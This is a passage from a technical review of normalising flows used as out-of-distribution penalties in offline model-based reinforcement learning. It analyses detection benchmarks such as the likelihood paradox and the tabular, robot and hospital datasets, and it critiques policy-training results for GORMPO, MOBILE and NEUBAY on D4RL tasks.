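Coordinates, typicality and entropy affect any density model, but normalising flows have an additional difficulty with data that form separate clusters. A flow maps the data smoothly and invertibly to a single Gaussian cluster, so it can stretch and bend space but cannot tear it. To model two clusters, it has to stretch a thin slice of the Gaussian across the gap between them, which places some probability in the gap. *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls these bridges density filaments.

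Suppose half of the records come from a normal distribution centred at −4 and half from one centred at 4, both with standard deviation 1. The true log-density at the midpoint is −8.9, well below a 1st-percentile threshold of about −4.9. To match it, a flow must stretch space by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, at the midpoint when it maps the Gaussian to the data. If training achieves a factor of only 50, the flow's log-density there is −4.8. This is above the threshold, so the midpoint gets no penalty even though it is four standard deviations from the centre of each cluster. If the true density in the gap is exactly zero, no finite stretch factor can match it.

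The gap between clusters of data may be the worst place for an agent to go. If every driver in a set of records passes an obstacle on the left or the right, the bridge of density that a flow leaves between the two clusters can run straight through the obstacle. The dynamics model has no data there and may not predict a crash. Bridges are usually narrow, so an agent exploring at random might rarely find one, but policy optimisation is more likely to because it searches for unpenalised reward.

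One remedy is to add layers so that the flow can stretch space further, and another is to use a mixture of flows, with one for each cluster, but both need more computation and memory. Adding randomness to the transformation also relaxes the constraint, though the likelihood may then be only approximate. Feng and colleagues instead change the base distribution. They draw a point from a Gaussian and accept it with a probability that a small network learns, redrawing after each rejection up to a fixed limit. The base has a gap where the acceptance probability is close to zero, so the flow doesn't need to create one by stretching.

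They compared this base with a mixture of Gaussians on three two-dimensional shapes, using RealNVP. The divergence from the target fell from 2.03 to 1.70 for two rings, and from 2.34 to 1.67 for a circle of separate Gaussians. The fit clearly improved but was still imperfect. Their method also uses class labels, which robot records usually lack. A designer might instead label each record with the policy or operator that collected it, if the clusters correspond to those labels.

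Osada and colleagues measure how unfamiliar an input x is by mapping it through the flow to z and back, then comparing the result with x. The two would match exactly in theory, but rounding errors grow where the flow stretches space strongly. They treat a larger discrepancy as a sign of unfamiliarity. To strengthen this signal, they shift z before mapping it back, by an amount that grows with its distance from the typical shell. The score uses the whole vector z, not only its length, so it can detect some inputs that pass the typicality test. Using it as a reward penalty would require a second pass through the flow at every imagined step.

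### Choosing features

Density is also sensitive to directions in which the data barely vary. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, that these directions can dominate the likelihood while containing little information about the data's overall structure. Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.001. If the dynamics model predicts readings that differ by 0.01, the log-likelihood falls by 50 nats. If the robot leans three standard deviations too far, it falls by only 4.5 nats. The harmless prediction error would push the penalty to its ceiling, and the dangerous lean would then add nothing to it.

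The hospital task may be prone to this problem, because its input contains six successive values of each measurement and neighbouring values are probably similar. Standardising the inputs would not help, since linear transformations do not change the penalty. The designer has to remove the uninformative directions or make the density model less sensitive to them.

The flow can be fitted to a compressed description of the data, produced by an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input from a shorter description. Duarte and colleagues report that this handles low-variance directions better. Feng and colleagues similarly fit their flow to the outputs of an object detector rather than to raw images. They warn that the result depends on the quality of the features, and that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect if the network gives them the same features as familiar ones.

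An agent's designer could fit the density to features that help predict the next state and reward. These features would keep the robot's lean, and would leave out the disagreement between the two sensors if it has no effect on the dynamics. But a network would have to learn them from the same incomplete records. If no recorded robot leaned far enough to fall, the network might never learn to distinguish a dangerous lean from a mild one, in which case no density fitted to its features could distinguish them either.

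## Tests of how well flows detect unfamiliar inputs

In a detection test, which involves no agent, the experimenter fits a flow to one dataset and checks whether it assigns higher log-likelihoods to held-out records from that dataset than to records from elsewhere. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random familiar input has a higher log-likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that unfamiliar inputs usually have higher log-likelihoods than familiar ones.

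### Clothing and handwritten digits

Flows looked well suited to this task because they compute an exact likelihood. In 2018, however, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that flows often gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than the images they were trained on. This is the likelihood paradox. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured it on several pairs of image collections. Their results for RealNVP include these:

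| Training images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.108 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.9999 |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.060 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.984 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.063 |

A flow trained on images of clothing gave a random digit a higher likelihood than a random garment in about 89% of pairs. A flow trained on digits detected clothing almost perfectly, so the digits, which are simpler images, had the higher likelihoods in both cases. Glow, another flow built from coupling layers, gave nearly the same numbers.

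Results on the clothing example vary with the setup. Kim and Yoon used a flow built from residual networks instead of coupling layers, and its raw likelihood separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of 0.88. They also prepared the images differently, so the architecture may not fully explain the result. Their flow still failed on house numbers when trained on animals and vehicles, with an AUROC of only 0.03.

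### How coupling layers come to favour simple images

A coupling layer shifts and rescales one part of an image by amounts computed from the other part. Large scale factors raise the log-determinant, which raises the likelihood. But they also push the output away from the centre of the Gaussian, which lowers the likelihood, unless the shift has already cancelled most of each pixel's value. The layer can keep the output near the centre while using large scale factors by predicting one part of the image from the other, subtracting the prediction and magnifying the small remainder.

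If the remainder has a typical size of 0.1, magnifying it to 1 contributes log 10, or 2.3 nats, per pixel. Making the predictions 10% more accurate adds another 0.1 nats per pixel, which comes to about 83 nats over the 784 pixels of a small grey image, but only 1.5 nats over the 14 numbers in the hopper's input.

RealNVP usually hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. A network trained on clothing learns that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar shades. This rule works just as well on digits, whose backgrounds are mostly black. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted each layer's outputs and found that the layers predicted the hidden pixels of digits accurately, although the flow had not been trained on digits.

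Kirichenko and colleagues then hid half the image at a time, so that neighbouring pixels were no longer available. In a three-layer flow, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, as expected. But the second and third layers produced almost perfect reconstructions, even for digits. No network trained on clothing could work out one half of a digit from the other. Instead, the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decoded it. They call this co-adaptation.

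The flows had enough capacity to tell two sets of images apart. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of one set and lower that of another, it separated them clearly. But training against one kind of unfamiliar image did not teach a flow to detect another kind. A flow trained to separate animals and vehicles from faces still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as animals and vehicles.

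Ordinary training doesn't guarantee low density at unfamiliar inputs either, because it only rewards density at the training points. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another with exactly the same values at every training point and arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points. The construction moves probability from regions away from the training points into tiny balls around those other points. Which of these densities a flow learns depends on its architecture and how it is trained.

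### Changing the coupling layers

If local prediction and co-adaptation cause the problem, making them harder should help. Kirichenko and colleagues tried two changes to the coupling layers.

One mask, the "cycle mask", divides the image into quadrants and updates each quadrant from the previous one. Information about a quadrant then has to pass through several layers before the flow can use it to predict that same quadrant. In flows of equal size trained on clothing, digits had higher likelihoods than clothing with the checkerboard mask, and still did on average with a mask that covered half the image. With the cycle mask, clothing had the higher average likelihood.

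The other change narrowed the networks inside each layer to a bottleneck of 10, 50 or 100 numbers, so that they could not just copy their input. Clothing then had higher likelihoods than digits at all three widths. Narrower bottlenecks lowered the likelihood of digits further but left the likelihood of clothing about the same, as expected if the diagnosis is right.

Neither change fully solved the harder problem. For flows trained on faces, house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods with both modifications.

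### Data that are not images

Kirichenko and colleagues found that RealNVP detected unfamiliar images better when they fitted it to features instead of pixels. They passed the images through a network already trained on a large image collection and used its 1,792 output features. The AUROC rose from 0.063 to 0.9999 for distinguishing faces from house numbers, and from 0.060 to 0.733 for distinguishing animals and vehicles from house numbers. The original images had 3,072 values each, less than twice the number of features, so high dimension alone can't explain the failure on pixels.

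They also tested two tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 features per record. These are close in size to the inputs in GORMPO's tasks, which have 14 to 73 numbers, and the RealNVP networks were similar too. Each table contains two classes, background events and signal events. Kirichenko and colleagues trained on one class and treated the other as unfamiliar:

| Features | Training class | AUROC |
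|---|---|---|
| 15 | Background | 0.838 |
| 15 | Signal | 0.707 |
| 50 | Background | 0.727 |
| 50 | Signal | 0.876 |

The familiar class had the higher average likelihood every time, so the paradox did not appear, but the two classes' likelihoods overlapped heavily. If the log-likelihoods of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold at the 1st percentile of the familiar class, as in GORMPO, would catch only about 6% to 24% of the unfamiliar records. Some of that overlap is probably harmless, because a signal event that looks exactly like a background event lies in a region the data cover well.

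Two tables are a small sample, but a much larger study found a similar pattern. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compared a flow's likelihood with 13 other methods on 47 tabular datasets. Reversed rankings were consistently rare, and the plain likelihood test was competitive with the other methods. The paper attributes this to tabular data having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features, and advises caution when there are many dimensions or strong correlations.

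### Newer methods for images and speech

For images, researchers have kept looking for a better measure than the raw likelihood. Some of the older alternatives fix one failure but introduce another. In Kim and Yoon's comparison, a test of whether z lies at its typical distance from the origin raised the AUROC for animals and vehicles against house numbers from 0.03 to 0.93, but lowered it for digits against clothing from 0.98 to 0.006.

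Kim and Yoon's method, which adds more noise to inputs that look less like the training data, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the first pair and 1.00 on the second. Since their similarity measure did about as well alone, they also tested whether the likelihood helps when similarity is less informative. They replaced the similarity values with random numbers that had an AUROC of about 0.76, and the combined method reached 0.78 to 0.82.

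This is less encouraging than it sounds, because the flow in that check was trained on house numbers and its raw likelihood had already reached at least 0.995 on the same pairs. Noise guided by a mediocre similarity measure made detection much worse than adding no noise. This is a risk for robot states, where a designer may have only a mediocre measure.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, don't use the likelihood at all. They run a continuous flow backwards from an image to its noise vector z, which has 3,072 entries. If the image is familiar, these entries should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Two statistics check this:

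- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the entries and compares them with the values expected from a normal distribution.
- The second statistic splits the sequence of entries into frequencies and divides the standard deviation of their power by the mean. The result is about 1 for independent noise and higher if some frequencies dominate.

Bomatter and colleagues convert each statistic to a percentile among held-back familiar images and take the larger one as the score. The false-alarm rate can then be set from familiar data alone. A poorly fitted flow will miss more unfamiliar images, but it won't raise that rate. The AUROCs were:

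| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| Faces | Animals and vehicles | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

The method has a known weakness with large plain backgrounds. The flow leaves them visible in z even when the image is familiar, which causes false alarms.

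The test would also lose much of its power on robot states, because it treats the entries of one vector as a sample and robot states have few entries. Even a simpler test that only checks whether the entries of z average to zero has this problem. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it can detect an average of about 0.05 with 3,072 entries, but the average has to reach 0.30 with 73 entries and 0.69 with 14. The frequency statistic also depends on the order of the entries, which is arbitrary for a robot's joints.

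Speech raises a different difficulty because the unfamiliar part may be a small piece of an otherwise ordinary recording. In *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for mispronounced sounds in 5,180 utterances by children aged 6 to 11. They used a published speech generator, a continuous flow trained on roughly 100,000 hours of speech. For each sound, they computed how the flow compresses or expands space only in that segment, treating the rest of the recording as context.

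The segment's likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.641, or 0.668 when Cao and colleagues measured it relative to a second condition. They also measured how straight a path each segment follows between data and noise, since training encourages straight paths for familiar speech. Straightness alone scored 0.516, barely above chance, but the relative version scored 0.738. A traditional method based on speech recognition did slightly worse, at 0.723, but the leading method of that kind did far better, at 0.915.

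RealNVP has no continuous path to measure, but scoring one part of an input at a time could suit control data. A total log-likelihood can hide a single badly wrong joint angle if the other coordinates are more typical than usual. However, Cao and colleagues tested only speech and a synthetic example, and Bomatter and colleagues tested only images.

### Shifted robot and patient records

Tumay and colleagues tested detection on the data that GORMPO uses. For each task, they picked five trajectories at random and made copies with Gaussian noise added to every observation and action. The noise had a fixed spread of 0.1 and a mean μ that they increased from test to test. They tested how well each of five density models separated the copies from the originals. The test sets contained 400 records for the hospital task, 7,992 for the hopper, 9,546 for the walker2d and 10,000 for the halfcheetah.

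There is less evidence than these numbers suggest, because successive steps of a trajectory resemble each other and each test set comes from only five trajectories. One unusual patient among the five could noticeably change the hospital results.

RealNVP detected the shifted records best on the hopper and walker2d datasets. Tumay and colleagues suggest that an explicit density helps because these datasets have many outliers around their main clusters. On the halfcheetah, whose data form two clusters, the variational autoencoder was the most consistent across the measures. This fits the known difficulty flows have in mapping a single Gaussian onto separate clusters, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

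A model's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another. On the robot data, the neural ODE and the diffusion model were worst at separating the records, with accuracy close to chance. On the hospital data, the neural ODE was best, with the other models close behind.

Tumay and colleagues looked for a cause in the noise that the diffusion model predicts. The predictions for original and shifted records had almost the same overall distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.025. They note that individual records could still differ, and that their rough likelihood bound may also be a cause.

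The paper interprets the strong results on the hospital data as a sign that valid patient states occupy a thin, well-defined region. The number of dimensions may also partly explain the results. With a perfect density for independent standard normal data, shifting every coordinate by half a standard deviation gives an AUROC of roughly 0.67 in 14 dimensions and 0.84 in 73. The same shift μ is therefore easier to detect in the hospital task than in the hopper task.

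### Good detection with a poor fit

One might expect the model that fits held-back data best to detect shifted data best. The average negative log-likelihoods that Tumay and colleagues report don't show this (lower values mean a better fit):

| Dataset | Best detector | Its average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | Variational autoencoder | 5.2 | −6.6 (RealNVP) |
| Hopper | RealNVP | 258.4 | −8.0 (neural ODE) |
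| Walker2d | RealNVP | −21.3 | −21.3 (RealNVP) |
| Hospital | Neural ODE | 80.4 | 4.3 (kernel density) |

Walker2d is the only task where the model that fits the data best also detects unfamiliar inputs best. Comparisons across density models are unreliable, as Tumay and colleagues warn. For example, they list a bandwidth of 1 for their Gaussian kernel density model. With that setting, no point in 14 dimensions can have a negative log-likelihood below 12.9, yet they report an average of 0.4 for the hopper. Their figure must therefore leave out a constant or use another scale.

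That doesn't explain why RealNVP's own average is so much higher on the hopper than on the walker2d. A few extreme records could be responsible. If 99% of the hopper's test records had a value of −8 and the other 1% had about 26,600, the average would be 258. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so misranking that 1% would lower it by at most 0.01, and RealNVP could still detect unfamiliar inputs very well despite its poor average.

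The outliers in the hopper data make this plausible, but Tumay and colleagues describe the walker2d data the same way, and RealNVP fitted the walker2d data well. The training run may also have gone wrong. Medians or repeated fits would help distinguish these explanations.

If extreme records made up more than 1% of the validation data, they would also make the threshold τ too low. This probably did not happen on the hopper, because RealNVP also did best there on the measures that depend on τ.

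### The error floor

On the hospital data, RealNVP's AUROC improved as μ grew, but its accuracy stayed roughly constant. Tumay and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which classifies 1% of familiar validation records as unfamiliar and so limits how low the error can go.

In a test set that is half original and half shifted records, misclassifying 1% of the originals lowers the maximum accuracy only to 99.5%. If accuracy had levelled off there, nearly all shifted records would already have been below the threshold, and the AUROC would have been at least about 0.99 throughout the plateau. This limit therefore can't explain an AUROC that rose by more than about 0.01 while accuracy stayed flat.

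τ may have been so low that many shifted records stayed above it even as their ranking improved, which would make the penalty too lenient. Alternatively, far more than 1% of the original test records may have fallen below τ, which would make the penalty too strict. This could easily happen if the five test patients differed from the validation patients. Reporting the two error rates separately, as Tumay and colleagues do for the robots, would show which problem occurred.

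### From pixels to state vectors

The outright reversal seen on images is probably uncommon for robot states. A slight advantage in predicting each coordinate adds up to far less over 14 or 23 numbers than over hundreds of pixels. A robot's joint angles and velocities also don't form large patches of nearly identical values. This fits the results on the physics tables and the 47 tabular datasets, as well as RealNVP's results on the hopper and the walker2d.

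The hospital data are closer to images, because successive readings resemble each other much as neighbouring pixels do. A coupling layer can therefore predict one reading from the previous one fairly well, even when the patient's overall condition is unfamiliar. Unusually steady readings would be the easiest to predict, like the plain background around a digit. The detection test showed no sign of a reversal on these data, but it did not include patients with such steady readings.

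### Noise and the states a policy seeks out

Tumay and colleagues used added noise to imitate the dynamics model's bad predictions, because a controlled test on the model's own rollouts is hard to set up. Noise is a poor substitute for those predictions in several ways.

Random noise is among the easiest changes to detect with a likelihood. Bomatter and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption to photographs of animals and vehicles. The likelihood reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all four kinds of random noise, but only 0.20 on Gaussian blur and 0.19 on reduced contrast. A dynamics model's overly smooth predictions resemble blur more than random noise. The noise in GORMPO's test has a small spread and mostly shifts the records, but even a little jitter would stand out in hospital readings that normally change slowly, and would turn whole-numbered pump settings into fractions.

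The shift is also artificial because it moves every angle, velocity and torque by about the same amount, which can produce combinations no robot could reach. A learned dynamics model preserves many of the relationships between coordinates, so its mistakes should look more natural and be harder to detect.

These tests differ from policy training mainly in how the states are selected. An AUROC averages over all the shifted records in the test, whereas policy training searches for states with high predicted reward and a low penalty. A detector that catches 98% of random shifts may therefore still miss the errors that the policy learns to exploit.

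The data that Tumay and colleagues removed from the robot datasets would be more realistic, since they are real states and actions, but they are hardly unfamiliar. On the hopper, they removed 40% of the records in the chosen region, or 22% of the whole dataset. If they chose those records at random within the region, the log-density there fell by only about a quarter of a nat, which a threshold at the 1st percentile would barely detect.

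On the hospital data, Tumay and colleagues compared rollouts from their dynamics model with the training records and found that the rollouts had low likelihoods. This suggests that density responds to the model's drift, but it doesn't show whether the least likely predictions were also the most wrong. Lu and colleagues tested this for ensemble-based penalties by comparing each penalty with the dynamics model's true error. The same test would work for a flow on the simulated robots, where the true next state is available, and we would learn more from it about a density penalty than from adding any amount of noise.

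## Policy training experiments in simulated continuous control

A RealNVP penalty clearly raised returns on one of three simulated robots when added to an algorithm with no other safeguard. It added almost nothing to an algorithm that already penalised ensemble disagreement, and a method with no penalty has since done well on many of the same benchmarks. The benefit seems to depend less on how well the flow detects unfamiliar states than on how the rest of the algorithm keeps its critic from overestimating.

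### A pendulum with a gap in its data

The simplest experiment is Lantz and colleagues' pendulum study, which used kernel density estimation instead of a flow. The data has a gap, and only one of the two ways to swing the pendulum up crosses it.

The dataset held 155,000 transitions from random actions, with a gap on the left between 72° and 108° from upright, where the dynamics model was less accurate than elsewhere. Lantz and colleagues always started training from rest. Over 2,000 episodes per setting, the share of swing-ups that went through the gap was 41% with a penalty of 2 per step, 36% with a penalty of 10, and 15% with a penalty of 30.

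Lantz and colleagues did no control run with a penalty of 0, so the results don't show how many crossings the smallest penalty prevented. Symmetry suggests that about half the swing-ups would go left without a penalty, but a single trained policy can favour one side by accident, and errors in the dynamics model could make the gap look better or worse than it is. They also don't report the spread across training runs, so the drop from 41% to 36% may be due to chance, though the drop to 15% is less likely to be.

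From rest, the two routes are mirror images, so in an accurate simulator even a small penalty should make the right-hand route better, but the difference may be too small to affect training. Each simulated step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a pendulum turning at 4 radians per second crosses the band in about three steps. A penalty of 2 per step reduces the total reward by about 6 over the crossing, less than the 9.9 that the task reward deducts for a single step hanging straight down. A penalty of 30 per step reduces it by about 90.

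### Robot benchmarks with a quarter of the data removed

For GORMPO, Tumay and colleagues used thinned versions of the "medium-expert" datasets from D4RL, a public collection. The original datasets mix records from a mediocre policy with records from an expert, and the thinning removed 22% to 27.5% of each. They trained each method three times. The table gives average scores on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, with the standard deviation across runs.

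| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 63.7 ± 8.2 | 4.8 ± 3.2 | 3.2 ± 1.2 |
| MBPO with RealNVP penalty | 86.0 ± 8.3 | 10.0 ± 9.0 | 10.1 ± 5.3 |
| MOBILE | 104.0 ± 1.6 | 95.2 ± 24.5 | 116.0 ± 2.4 |
| MOBILE with RealNVP penalty | 104.6 ± 1.2 | 95.5 ± 29.8 | 118.0 ± 2.7 |

The clearest gain is on HalfCheetah, where the penalty raised MBPO's score by 22 points. With only three runs per method, the 95% confidence interval for that gain is about 4 to 41 points, so the penalty probably helped, but by an uncertain amount.

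On the hopper and walker2d, MBPO failed with and without the penalty. Tumay and colleagues attribute this to how the episodes end. A halfcheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, but a hopper or walker2d episode ends when the robot falls. A small prediction error near a fall can decide whether an imagined episode continues, so the dynamics model may reward an agent for steps it would never get to take.

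Short rollouts are another likely cause. Ni and colleagues trained NEUBAY, their penalty-free method, with several rollout lengths on the complete medium-expert datasets:

| Rollout length | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 71.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 steps | 98.7 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 256 steps | 108.0 | 115.8 | 118.4 |
| Adaptive | 109.5 | 114.8 | 120.7 |

The short-rollout scores come from datasets with no records missing, yet they look much like MBPO's scores on the thinned data. The halfcheetah scores passably, while the other two robots score very poorly. The thinning therefore probably has little to do with MBPO's failure in the GORMPO experiments.

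Ni and colleagues trace the collapse to the critic's overestimates, which carry more weight in short rollouts. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate for the last state has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps but only 0.08 after 256. GORMPO's RealNVP penalty subtracts at most 0.8 per step, which can do little to correct values that have already diverged. NEUBAY differs from MBPO in other ways, and its remaining settings were chosen for long rollouts, so the comparison is suggestive but not controlled.

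MOBILE already restrains its critic, and adding the RealNVP penalty made almost no difference. Scores changed by 0.6 points on halfcheetah, 0.3 on hopper and 2.0 on walker2d, none larger than about one standard error.

The density penalty also had little lost performance to recover. MOBILE's published scores on the complete datasets are 108.2 for the halfcheetah, 112.6 for the hopper and 115.2 for the walker2d. With a quarter of the data removed, its score fell by about 4 points on the halfcheetah and did not fall on the walker2d. The average fell a long way only on the hopper, and one bad run could account for that. A benchmark with a real gap in the data, like the pendulum's, would test a density penalty harder than one that keeps more than half the records in the affected region.

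Tumay and colleagues also tested the MOBILE version on complete "medium" datasets, which come from a single mediocre policy:

| Method | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 74.6 | 107.0 | 87.7 |
| With RealNVP | 75.1 ± 1.0 | 103.0 ± 0.1 | 88.0 ± 1.5 |
| With variational autoencoder | 76.5 ± 0.7 | 104.0 ± 0.9 | 88.2 ± 2.1 |
| With diffusion | 73.4 ± 1.8 | 93.6 ± 16.4 | 91.1 ± 0.7 |

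Ni and colleagues took MOBILE's results from its original paper instead of rerunning the method. They note that those runs used three million updates, whereas GORMPO's runs on the thinned data used at most one million. If GORMPO's runs on the medium datasets were equally short, that could explain its lower hopper scores. RealNVP's gains on the other two robots are too small to mean much, so these results provide no good evidence that a flow penalty helps MOBILE when the data are complete.

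### Stability across training runs

An average return can hide how often training fails, which a designer who deploys one policy needs to know. The RealNVP penalty also did little to reduce variation between runs. The standard deviation across runs stayed at about 8 for MBPO on the halfcheetah and rose from 24.5 to 29.8 for MOBILE on the hopper.

The hopper figures probably reflect one bad run. Three runs would give an average of 95.5 and a standard deviation of 29.8 if two scored about 113 and the third about 61. Kernel density estimation gave almost the same figures, and plain MOBILE probably had a bad run too. The variational autoencoder, the diffusion model and the neural ODE each finished close to 113 in all three runs.

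Tumay and colleagues describe this as an 18.7% improvement over MOBILE. But if every version had a one-in-three chance of a bad run, any one version would still have three good runs about 30% of the time, and at least three of the five versions would each have three good runs about 16% of the time. The result is encouraging, but showing that these penalties prevent failures would take many more runs.

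A density penalty can also sharply reduce the performance of an algorithm that works well without it. On walker2d, MOBILE averaged 116.0 alone but 49.2 ± 40.7 with a neural ODE penalty, so at least one run must have scored below 26. Tumay and colleagues link this drop to fluctuations in the penalty during training and to the uncertain timing of falls.

A nearest-neighbour method provides better evidence for a stabilising effect. Geo-IQL, the algorithm in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, adds a penalty to IQL, a model-free method that learns only from recorded actions. Before training, Geo-IQL measures the average distance from each recorded state-action pair to its ten nearest neighbours and lowers the reward for the most isolated 70%. Because the method uses no rollouts, the penalty makes the agent value rare records less rather than keeping it away from imagined states.

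The tests used "medium-replay" datasets, which contain everything an agent recorded while learning to reach a mediocre level. Over five runs on the hopper, the average score rose from 80.1 to 98.9 and the standard deviation fell from 21.8 to 5.3. If scores are normally distributed, chance would produce such a large difference in spread only about 2% of the time. The standard deviation also fell on the halfcheetah and the walker2d, though much less, and the average scores hardly changed.

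The rise in the hopper average is less certain. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2024) lists a published score of 94.7 for plain IQL on the same dataset. Geo-IQL beat that score by only about 4 points, so much of the apparent improvement may come from baseline runs that happened to score low.

Tumay and colleagues chose rollout lengths that kept the critic stable, so the reported runs exclude settings where it was less stable. They checked λ with two runs per setting, which is too few to show how often a run fails by chance. They plot the penalty during training but not the critic's values, which would show more directly whether the penalty limits overestimation.

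### Did better detection give better policies?

Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection of unfamiliar inputs generally leads to better policies, with the hopper as an exception. On the robot tasks, the evidence looks like this:

| Robot | Best detector | Best return with MBPO | Best return with MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | Variational autoencoder | Variational autoencoder (89.9) | Variational autoencoder (106.0) |
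| Hopper | RealNVP | Diffusion (14.1) | Diffusion and variational autoencoder (113.0) |
| Walker2d | RealNVP | RealNVP (10.1) | RealNVP (118.0) |

The best detector produced the best MBPO policy on two of the three robots, but this is weak support, because picking one of the five density models at random for each robot would match at least twice about 10% of the time. The margins are also small. On the walker2d, RealNVP scores 118.0 with MOBILE, against 117.0 for three other density models. Its 10.1 with MBPO is the highest score, but all the MBPO policies fail on that robot.

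The diffusion model is a more serious problem for the claim because it gave original and shifted records nearly the same likelihoods, yet its penalty raised MBPO's halfcheetah score to 85.7, almost exactly as much as RealNVP's did. If a poor detector helps as much as a good one, part of the benefit may come from making imagined rewards lower than recorded ones. Tumay and colleagues hint at this when they note that density models with nonzero penalties worked on the halfcheetah.

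A control experiment could separate the two effects by applying the same average penalty to randomly chosen imagined steps. If MBPO still improved by 20 points, detection would not be the reason.

Tumay and colleagues attribute the hopper exception to the pessimism of the diffusion model's nearly constant penalty. Such a penalty can't guide an agent back to familiar states, but it might still help by lowering the critic's values everywhere. At the λ of 0.5 used with MOBILE, a full penalty on every step lowers a long-run value by up to 50, while the long-run value of a good hopper policy is about 360.

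The exception may not be real, though. Diffusion's small lead over RealNVP with MBPO could easily be chance, and RealNVP trails with MOBILE mainly because of what looks like one failed run. The variational autoencoder had the worst hopper score with MBPO (2.3) but tied for the best with MOBILE, so the ranking of density models on hopper depends on the base algorithm or on chance.

Tumay and colleagues checked whether the policies stayed near their data, since even a reliable link between detection and return would not show this. They plotted the policies' states and actions with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions. MBPO's policies mostly left the data on the hopper and the walker2d. With a RealNVP penalty, the walker2d policy stayed close to the data but did not overlap with it. On the halfcheetah, the RealNVP version deviated very little.

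These t-SNE plots suggest that the penalty moves policies toward the training data, but t-SNE distorts distances, so the plots can't show how far a policy strayed. A better measure would be the share of steps in the real simulator that fall below the threshold τ, or the distance from each step to the nearest record.

### Long rollouts without a penalty

In December 2025, Ni and colleagues challenged the assumption that offline agents need an explicit penalty. Their Bayesian method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over the dynamics models that fit the data, whereas a cautious method optimises for something close to the worst case among those models.

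The method trains 128 dynamics models and keeps the best 100. Each rollout starts at a recorded state and uses one of these models throughout, which keeps the simulated dynamics consistent. The policy has a memory, so in a real episode it can compare what happens with what it has learned, and adapt.

A rollout stops for disagreement only when the disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. The critic still estimates the return that would have followed, so the agent is not penalised for reaching that point. The method is also given the simulator's rules for when a robot has fallen, which removes one of the problems that Tumay and colleagues blame for MBPO's failures.

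NEUBAY's dynamics models use layer normalisation to keep predictions from exploding over long rollouts. It rescales the signals inside the network, which limits how far one step can move the predicted state. Without layer normalisation, the largest errors exploded in 16 of 18 tests.

NEUBAY's results vary widely by task. On the twelve D4RL robot datasets, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best cautious method. On nine similar datasets from the NeoRL collection, it averaged 64.7 against 73.3. In mazes where the agent gets a reward only at the goal, it scored about 29 against 65.

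The type of data explains part of this pattern. Ni and colleagues divided the datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and how widely it covered the possible states and actions. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage.

NEUBAY can also be unstable. On the walker2d medium dataset, it set a new best average of 106.4, but with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs. The cautious method that was strongest overall scored 93.1 on the same dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A designer who can train only one policy might well prefer the cautious method despite its lower average.

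### What happened when a penalty was added

Ni and colleagues then added a penalty based on ensemble disagreement to NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged. They divided the disagreement by its average over the dataset, so a step with average disagreement receives a penalty of λ.

| λ | D4RL robots, average | NeoRL robots, average | Hopper, medium data | Halfcheetah, random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
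| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 52.2 | 35.6 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 105.8 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 19.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 64.8 | 1.2 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance on average, and weak ones made little difference on D4RL. A large exception was the hopper's medium dataset, where a penalty of 0.2 nearly doubled the score, bringing it level with the cautious methods.

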